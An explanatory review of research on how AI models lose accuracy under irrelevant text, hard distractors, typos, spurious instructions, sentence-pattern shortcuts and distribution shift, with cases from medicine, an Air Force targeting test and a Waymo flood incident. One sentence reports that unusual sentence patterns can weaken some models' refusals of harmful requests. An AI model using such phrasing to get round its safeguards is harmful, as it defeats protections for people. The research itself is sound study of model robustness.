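| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much better on GPQA after 10,000 tokens of nonsense, and the content of the nonsense makes this hard to explain. A low instability score can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed, but it was only 3.8% without the added text.

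These scores date from July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. Newer models may be more stable, since GPT-5.5 was more stable than GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks, though not on SimpleQA.

### Which answers change

The nonsense hardly affected most questions. The tenth that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change. When asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool without the nonsense but answered Napoli with it. When asked which of ten letters, described as vowels, lacks a vertical line of symmetry, it wrongly chose Z without the nonsense but correctly chose E with it. About 60% of the errors that the nonsense introduced on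 MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while nearly all of those on SimpleQA were factual.

The affected questions differed from model to model. Across pairs of models, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise alone cannot explain this, because each model's changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its own answers. On MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have been measured as at least 0.22. An engineer therefore cannot find a model's affected questions by testing a different model. If two models rarely go wrong on the same questions, comparing their answers should catch some of these errors, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

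It is also hard to tell from a question whether irrelevant text will change the model's answer. Ambiguous wording did not predict which answers would change. Answers were more likely to change on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, but the correlation was only 0.21, and this inconsistency did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

Adding even ten tokens of nonsense to a prompt changed some answers, but the effects of short additions poorly predicted the effects of long ones. For GPT-5.4, the effects of adding 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with the effects of adding 100, but only 0.08 with the effects of adding 10,000. The kind of text mattered somewhat less than its length. Random web pages, random tokens and earlier questions with their answers all made GPT-5.4 unstable, and the questions they affected partly overlapped.

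Losses shrank when models reasoned before answering. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Even a little reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5, but more reasoning did not remove the remaining losses. People often use these models with reasoning turned on, so the table probably overstates the losses they would see on similar questions.

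Training a model to follow instructions can improve its average accuracy while making its worst losses from irrelevant text larger. For the open model Gemma 4 12B, this training raised accuracy on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the worst-tail loss from 24.5 points to 40.7.

### Distractors that resemble the question

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger falls in average scores. They tested seven models on eleven sets of tasks, including answering questions from supplied documents, solving mathematics problems and handling customer requests with software tools. Each task had one version without distractors and three with them. The distractors were random documents, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question but does not help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the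 hard negatives for most tasks, and the researchers discarded any that gave away the answer or changed the question. The document-based tasks already included hard negatives.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents and 48.0 with hard negatives, relative falls of 9% and 38.3%. These scores are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest results:

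harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. Using ordinary means of the same eleven results instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls from 80.2 to 74.2 (about 7%) with random documents and to 57.0 (about 29%) with hard negatives. The choice of mean matters most for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives lowered its score by 80.6%, but its ordinary mean falls by about 45%. The difference comes mostly from one set of shopping tasks on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

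Even by the ordinary mean, these drops are far larger than the changes Zhang and colleagues found with nonsense words. The type of task explains part of the difference. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, but on MultihopRAG, where it had to combine facts from several documents, its score fell from 84 to 33. Misleading passages do more harm in document tasks because the model has to decide which passages to trust, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to answer it.

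Both papers tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Added text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Random documents (Lee and colleagues) | 78.2% | 75.3% |
| Hard negatives (Lee and colleagues) | 78.2% | 73.2% |
| Unrelated chat history (Lee and colleagues) | 78.2% | 65.9% |

Lee and colleagues' scores start higher partly because they set the model to reason at length and counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. The two papers agree to within a point for random material. The unrelated chat lowered scores the most, although it resembled the question less than the hard negatives did. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers were least stable after a series of unrelated questions and answers. They suggest that this text has the most effect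 because its format is most like the task.

The papers' findings about reasoning seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and answered correctly less often. They conclude that longer reasoning often worsens performance when distractors are present. But a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this pattern does not show that shorter reasoning would have helped. Nonsense words also give a model nothing plausible to reason about, unlike a document on the right subject.

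Some models ignore irrelevant material well in simpler tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models four-step deductions and mixed unrelated rules into the prompts. Most models stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and Qwen3.5-9B still got every problem right with 128. Because it made no errors, its score does not conceal losses offset by gains, as the averages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. A few models did worse, such as the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 65% with 64 extra rules.

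### How a little irrelevant text can do most of the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how the damage grows with the share of misleading text. Each prompt had one passage with the answer, plus enough filler passages to reach a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the filler was harmless, such as a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. The rest was hard distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's subject that did not contain the answer.

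The researchers compared the accuracy lost when hard distractors rose from 0% to 10% of the filler with the loss when they rose from 0% to 100%. If every distractor did equal damage, the first tenth would cause 10% of the total loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, it caused 58% in one test. The share varied between models and datasets. It was usually well above 10%, though in a few cases the first tenth caused no loss.

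Gao and colleagues explain this by attention, the process by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to its next prediction. Attention works like a fixed budget, since the weights on all the tokens must add up to 1. If p is the share of hard distractors and r is how many times more attention a hard distractor gets than harmless filler, then in a long prompt the attention on the right passage is roughly proportional to

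1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, r averaged about 340 in the parts of the network that look up information. The formula then gives the following, where 100% is the attention on the right passage when there are no hard distractors:

| Share of hard distractors | Attention left on the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 0.3% |

Accuracy falls less steeply than attention, because a model can sometimes answer correctly with very little attention on the right passage. The formula still explains why the first few distractors matter so much and why removing only some of them hardly helps. The researchers also cut prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either hard distractors or random passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount either way, so the improvement came from the shorter prompt. Removing hard distractors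 was clearly better only when almost none were left. A system that searches for documents and passes them to a model may therefore do better by retrieving fewer, more relevant documents than by filtering a large collection afterwards.

Completely unrelated text also draws attention away from the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small open models with prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of what they were, relative to any word whose score did not change.

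The researchers traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the components of a network that carry information from one token to another. Without the extra sentence, these heads attend mostly to the question and raise the score of the right answer. With it, they shift some of their attention to the sentence and pass on words related to computers. However, most of the fall in the score for "Berlin" came from the heads passing on less information from the question, not from anything in the added sentence that lowered the score.

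To test this, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text. Across four sets of arithmetic and document questions, this restored 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors, and the models could still use helpful text. Blocking twenty heads restored only about 30%, because some of the extra heads also read useful information. Someone still has to specify which part of the prompt to block, so the method does not solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. The experiments covered models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, and much larger models may work differently.

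### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues tried to help models cope with distractors. Telling the models how to handle long prompts made little difference, and training them to imitate good answers to questions with distractors usually lowered their scores. The researchers attribute the lower scores to forgetting, meaning that the new training overwrote abilities the models already had.

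Reinforcement learning worked better. The model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An ordinary reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by guessing or by remembering the answer, even if the distractors confused it. Lee and colleagues added a reward for finding the useful information. The model had to copy or paraphrase that information between two markers in its reasoning, and another model checked the result against a reference.

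The harmonic mean scores with hard negatives were:

| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The additional reward raised all three scores by about two points. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, most of it came from the additional reward, but the total improvement was small. The method also requires training data in which someone has marked the useful information.

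Training by imitation may work better as part of a model's main training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a new model, says that irrelevant documents at first lowered the model's score on factual questions by 30% to 40%, relative to its score without them. After its developers trained it on questions and answers accompanied by irrelevant text, the drop shrank to 10%. Earlier training on long synthetic documents had improved the model's scores on standard tests of long prompts, so those tests had not revealed how easily irrelevant documents distracted it.

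### Typing errors and unrelated instructions

Misspelling words in a question can lower a model's accuracy more than adding extra words. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typing error in one word in ten, such as "expkains" for "explains", or added fillers such as "um" and "you know". On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original questions, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with errors that replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and 56.9% with errors that swapped two letters.

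Across four benchmarks, wrong-key typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. So reasoning did not help against typing errors, although it did help against nonsense words. Typing errors in numbers accounted for most of the failures in arithmetic, and these can change the question, so part of the loss there may not reflect a weakness in the models.

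Zhu and colleagues propose that a misspelled word breaks into rare tokens, which carry the wrong information and draw attention away from the rest of the question. A test that kept prompts at about the same length gave mixed evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding. It scored lower with wrong keys (64.2%), which fits the explanation, but higher with swapped letters (68.2%), which does not. A larger analysis of 4,160 examples supported the explanation more clearly.

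Irrelevant instructions can also raise scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona that did not mention the task, then kept and varied those that gave the best results. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with the best instructions for each, compared with 68.0% with prompts that a program had tuned for each task and at most 60.1% with standard general-purpose prompts. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did no better with the irrelevant instructions than when told to think step by step.

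Because a search found these instructions, the results show how far wording can move a score, not how far a typical irrelevant instruction moves it. Batorski and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that strict answer matching can exaggerate the effect of wording, since it counts a right answer in an unexpected format as wrong. In other searches, the researchers looked for instructions that made models choose the first option or a wrong answer. These instructions were somewhat related to their purpose, because the researchers had asked for themes of being first or of misdirection.

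### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Language models can also learn shortcuts in the strict sense, because some sentence patterns occur mostly with one topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same order of parts of speech. Here the sentence pattern is the spurious feature, and the meaning of the question is the core feature.

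Researchers trained OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. It still got 93% right when the researchers replaced words in the usual pattern with their opposites. Random words in the same pattern lowered its accuracy to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough for the model to answer reliably.

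The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence patterns, but its design made this almost unavoidable. Shaib and colleagues used deliberately vague wording that indicated only that two things were related. A person who read that Paris "shares an established relationship with" something could not tell whether the answer should be a country or a river. In training, the sentence pattern was the best clue to which kind of fact to give. A stricter test would use sentences that also name the relation plainly, to measure whether the model follows the wording or the pattern.

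Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in finished models. When judging whether short messages were positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% on reworded prompts with familiar sentence patterns and 36% on those with unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. GPT-4o had therefore already failed on the patterns they called unfamiliar, and it would be expected to score lower on close variations of them whatever the cause. OLMo 2 7B, the only model known to have trained on these messages, fell from 85% to 48%, but the researchers sorted its patterns in the same way. They also found that unusual sentence patterns can weaken some models' refusals of harmful requests.

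## Comparisons of many models on naturally changed data

In the experiments on backgrounds and prompts, researchers chose what to change. In other studies, researchers collect new data from a different place, time or instrument and compare many trained models' scores on the old and new data. These studies are worse at isolating a cause, but they measure how much accuracy models lose under changes that occur in practice. Comparing many models also shows whether those that do better on familiar data do better on the changed data too.

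### How far accuracy falls

The mildest of these tests tried to change nothing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the same instructions. On the 10,000 new pictures, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fitted the results well:

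new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old pictures would score about 68.6% on the new ones, and a 60% model about 46.4%.

Scores on the new pictures fell slightly less for the newest models than for older ones, and the ranking barely changed. If years of tuning on the same test pictures had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures.

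*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall to how the pictures were selected. The selection relied on how many workers agreed that a picture showed its labelled object. Ratings from a few workers are noisy, so pictures chosen for high ratings tend to be less clear than their ratings suggest. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models are brittle, but it shows how much a score can depend on small details of data collection.

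Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), made much larger changes. They asked people to photograph household objects at home, with the background, the rotation of the object and the camera angle all chosen at random. Of the 313 classes in their 50,000 pictures, 113 also appear in ImageNet. On those classes, networks trained on ImageNet did 40% to 45% worse than on ImageNet's own pictures. The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from the backgrounds, because the rotations and camera angles changed too.

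WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, moved these comparisons closer to real applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in each field to choose realistic changes. Five of the results were:

| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs (macro-F1) | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
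| Finding heads of wheat in photographs (accuracy) | Europe to North America | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code (accuracy on function and class names) | Code collections | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model can score lower in a new place because the task is harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder for any model to pick out. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new conditions and tested both models under the new ones. The "familiar" score is the second model's, so the gap shows how much the first model lost by never training on the new conditions. The tumour figures lack this control, so part of that gap could come from harder slides.

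WILDS can't show how often such falls in performance occur, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They left out datasets where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in new locations. They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts, including Group DRO, and on most of the datasets none did better than ordinary training.

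### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for a general pattern. They trained thousands of models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large convolutional networks and transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay close to a rising line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

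Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers more of the scale than one from 50% to 51%. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data gets 69% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 93%. The fitted line had an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet test set and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings changed accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but the models stayed on the line.

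The tissue slides were an exception. Models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Their accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for choosing between them.

Some researchers took the pattern, which they call "accuracy on the line", to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, because such shortcuts should make the line slope downwards and downward lines seldom appeared. For example, suppose some networks rely more than others on grass to recognise cows. If that reliance raises accuracy on familiar photographs and lowers it on photographs of cows at the beach, the networks that score best on the familiar photographs should score worst on the beach ones.

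This inference has a gap even if we ignore subgroups, because the slope depends only on differences between models. If every network relied on grass to the same degree, all of them would lose accuracy on beach images, and the better ones could still be more accurate than the rest.

### Subsets where the pattern reverses

A rising average can also hide a group of inputs on which better models do worse. Suppose a shifted test set has 700 daylight photographs and 300 infrared photographs taken at night:

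| Model | Familiar data | Daylight (700) | Night (300) | All shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 40% | 61% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 30% | 65% |

Each model scores 10 points higher than the previous one by day and 10 points lower at night. The average rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points each time, so a plot of the last column against the first shows a rising line, even though model C is the worst of the three for night-time use.

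Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same familiar data. It records each model's familiar accuracy and whether the model gets each shifted example right. It then looks for the S examples that minimise

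corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the chosen examples)

where the correlation runs across models. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the computer gives each example an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights step by step, much as in training a network.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models can't produce the result.

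| Shifted data | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday objects, another collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
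| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap animals, new location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that unusual models do not affect their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, where a smaller subset of 30,000 has a correlation of −0.99 by either measure, but not for hospital 5 or the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive.

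Choosing examples because they reverse a pattern can produce a reversal by chance. Even if every model guessed at random, a search could find examples that the models with high scores on familiar data happened to get wrong. Such luck would not carry over to other models, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of their models, tuned the method on another 20%, and measured the correlations on the remaining 20%. The X-ray reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to choose the examples and those used to measure the correlations came from different design families. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the large reversals.

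It is less certain that shortcuts cause these negative correlations. All the models learned from the same familiar data, so they share its labelling habits as well as its spurious features. The X-ray collections followed different labelling guidelines. If the new hospital counts a borderline shadow as a finding and the old ones did not, which would be concept shift, the predictions of the models that learned the old rule best will differ from the new labels most often. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out bad labels by checking the examples that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was usually near zero. But if nearly every model fails on an example, accuracy hardly varies between models and no correlation can appear, so the check provides little evidence about labels that only the better models fail to match.

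The subsets are also hard to describe. In the X-rays, a category of less common conditions of the lung's lining made up 68% of the subset, slightly more than its 61% share of the whole. Other models generated inconsistent descriptions of the photographs. Picking the pictures least like the training data did not find the reversed subsets either. An engineer who knows that such a subset exists may still be unable to tell whether a new input belongs to it.

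A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, because it measures only how consistently better models do worse. The reversed subset contains 77% of the X-rays, so average accuracy rises if accuracy on the other 23% improves a little over three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls.

The study shows that a rising line does not rule out harmful shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging. They changed this to "can be" in the conference version, and the softer wording fits the evidence better. Averages similarly hid losses when nonsense words changed language models' answers to individual questions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a fix for cases where nobody knows the affected groups in advance, but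 it raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.9 and 6.1 points on two sets of hospital records.

### What larger and more varied training data did

Most image models in the early comparisons were trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures or on smaller collections. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. It could sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet, and its accuracy on changed pictures was far higher than the old line predicted. For a model with 68% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, the trend among networks trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% on sketches of the same objects. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a version of CLIP that scored 69% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the sketches.

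Later models improved on this considerably. The table combines CLIP's scores with those that *TuringViT* (2026) gives for two newer models:

| Model | Image–text pairs | ImageNet | New ImageNet test | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a small version | 400 million | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| SigLIP2-L | 10 billion | 83.1% | 77.4% | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| TuringViT-24L | 850 million | 83.9% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 73.6% |

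The best model of 2019 lost 10.7 points on the new ImageNet test, and TuringViT-24L loses 5.9. Most of the large drop on ObjectNet has disappeared, so the 2019 result no longer describes current image models. ObjectNet scores aren't directly comparable with ImageNet's, though, because the two share only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The newer models are also larger and take sharper images as input, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. TuringViT's developers isolated it using a smaller version of the model, keeping the network and training recipe fixed while raising the number of pairs from 20 million to 850 million. Accuracy rose throughout, most of all on ObjectNet and a set of deliberately difficult photographs, with no sign of levelling off.

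Both better data and more data helped. With the same 25 million pictures, replacing the captions from the web with more accurate ones raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 36.6% to 53.7%. Later, removing the worst fifth of the picture-caption pairs raised it from 63.1% to 68.5%. Adding more pictures, along with videos that show objects from changing angles, raised the accuracy of the full-scale version of the same network from 75.7% to 79.7%. The figure of 850 million pairs understates what went into training TuringViT, however, because the network was first trained to match the internal values of an existing CLIP model.

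Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test pictures with noise, masks, pasted objects and changes of style, and measured how often the altered pictures fooled each model. On average, models with ten times as much training data were fooled 3.2% less often, and models ten times larger were fooled 13.4% less often. Some models trained on carefully chosen pictures did better than others trained on far more data. These were existing models that differed in many ways, so the averages are weaker evidence about causes than TuringViT's experiment.

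The benefit extends beyond everyday photographs to medical scans. *nnFoundation* (2026) pre-trained a model on a large, varied collection of three-dimensional scans, adapted it to one dataset and tested it on another from different hospitals, scanners and patients. Of the models compared, it performed best overall under these shifts.

### Better extrapolation or wider coverage

Training on more data could improve a network's scores on changed data in two ways. The network might learn features that still work under conditions absent from its training data. Or the larger training set might include the test conditions, in which case a test that was out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet is an ordinary test for CLIP. Either could produce the same scores, but only the first gives a reason to trust the network under other unfamiliar conditions.

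Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the simplest form of the second explanation, that CLIP had seen near-copies of the test pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every picture more similar than that from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. This took out 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above what the old line predicts. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

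But other sketches remained in the training data. A test sketch of a dog might have lost its closest matches while thousands of sketches of cats stayed in. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore removed all the drawings, paintings and other renditions they could detect. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION without duplicates, or about 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The collection from the earlier experiment still contained about 12 million, although close matches to six test sets had been removed. When they trained CLIP on 57 million photographs and no renditions, it did much worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web-scale data creates an "illusion"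 of generalisation to new kinds of input.

The two experiments are consistent if a network needs to train on some sketches but not on sketches of every object. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. A network trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, for example, might recognise a sketch of a dog. Handling such a new combination would be useful, but it would not show that the network could handle a style missing from its training data.

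Coverage doesn't explain everything. LAION's closest matches to the ObjectNet pictures were not noticeably closer than ImageNet's, and removing the closest ones changed accuracy by less than half a point. TuringViT's 17-point gain from better captions is stronger evidence, because the network learned more from the same pictures, with no change in coverage. TuringViT's developers attribute the remaining gaps to coverage and expect more sketches and unusual viewpoints to help.

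Tests of models with secret or very large training sets are hard to interpret. Salaudeen and colleagues ran general-purpose vision-language models on their reversed subsets and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. The models may have avoided the shortcuts in the original training data because they never trained on it, or they may have trained on the test examples, since many of these datasets are public. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pre-training data.

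Someone who controls the training data can separate the explanations by training a model without one condition and then testing it on that condition, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues did with renditions. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this. It can test the model on new scans from its own machines to learn how well it works there now, but not how well it will work after the hospital replaces a scanner.

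## Failures recorded in medicine, driving and defence

Doctors learned early that a network could work well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and worse at others. Later records come from a US Air Force test and from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo's records are the most detailed, because federal rules require it to report safety defects. They also show that when its cars failed and it had no repair ready, the company stopped using them where they had failed.

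### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. It scored networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

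About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by source alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network could have learned this shortcut, since networks trained to identify the source of an X-ray were right more than 99.9% of the time.

The researchers then varied the strength of the cue by making pneumonia equally common at both sources in some training sets and ten times as common at one source in others. The tenfold difference raised scores on new X-rays from the same two sources, but not on X-rays from Indiana. An ordinary test had therefore given the network a higher score for recognising the hospital. The study is evidence of a weakness but not of harm to patients, because these were research networks working on stored images.

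The problem was still present in the 2025 comparison by Salaudeen and colleagues, where the models that did best at familiar hospitals tended to do worse on most of the X-rays from a new one. But AI systems can also help at many sites at once. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women at twelve German screening sites. Radiologists who used an AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

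That system labelled only the mammograms it scored as clearly normal or highly suspicious. Radiologists read every mammogram, labelled or not. The result therefore reflects doctors and software working together, and would not show a network error that a radiologist corrected.

### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

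Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence stayed at about 90%. An analyst who trusted that figure would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 answers but get about 75. Rejecting low-confidence answers would probably have caught few of these mistakes.

The result is striking, but the evidence is limited. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson did not give the number of trials or the accuracy under the original conditions, or say whether the program was a neural network. He blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, likewise attributes such failures in general to training data with too many examples from one viewpoint and too few from others.

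The obvious answer is to collect more data, but this is hard for an air force, which may have plenty of overhead pictures of a rival's missiles and almost none from other angles. Some developers therefore generate artificial pictures. Companies that build driverless cars can collect data more easily because they can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side. Waymo's cars have still failed in conditions that are uncommon on the road.

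### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but drove on. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and warned that driving into such water can cause a loss of control.

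Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing refers to "additional" restrictions, which suggests that Waymo already excluded some such conditions but that those restrictions had not kept its cars off this road.

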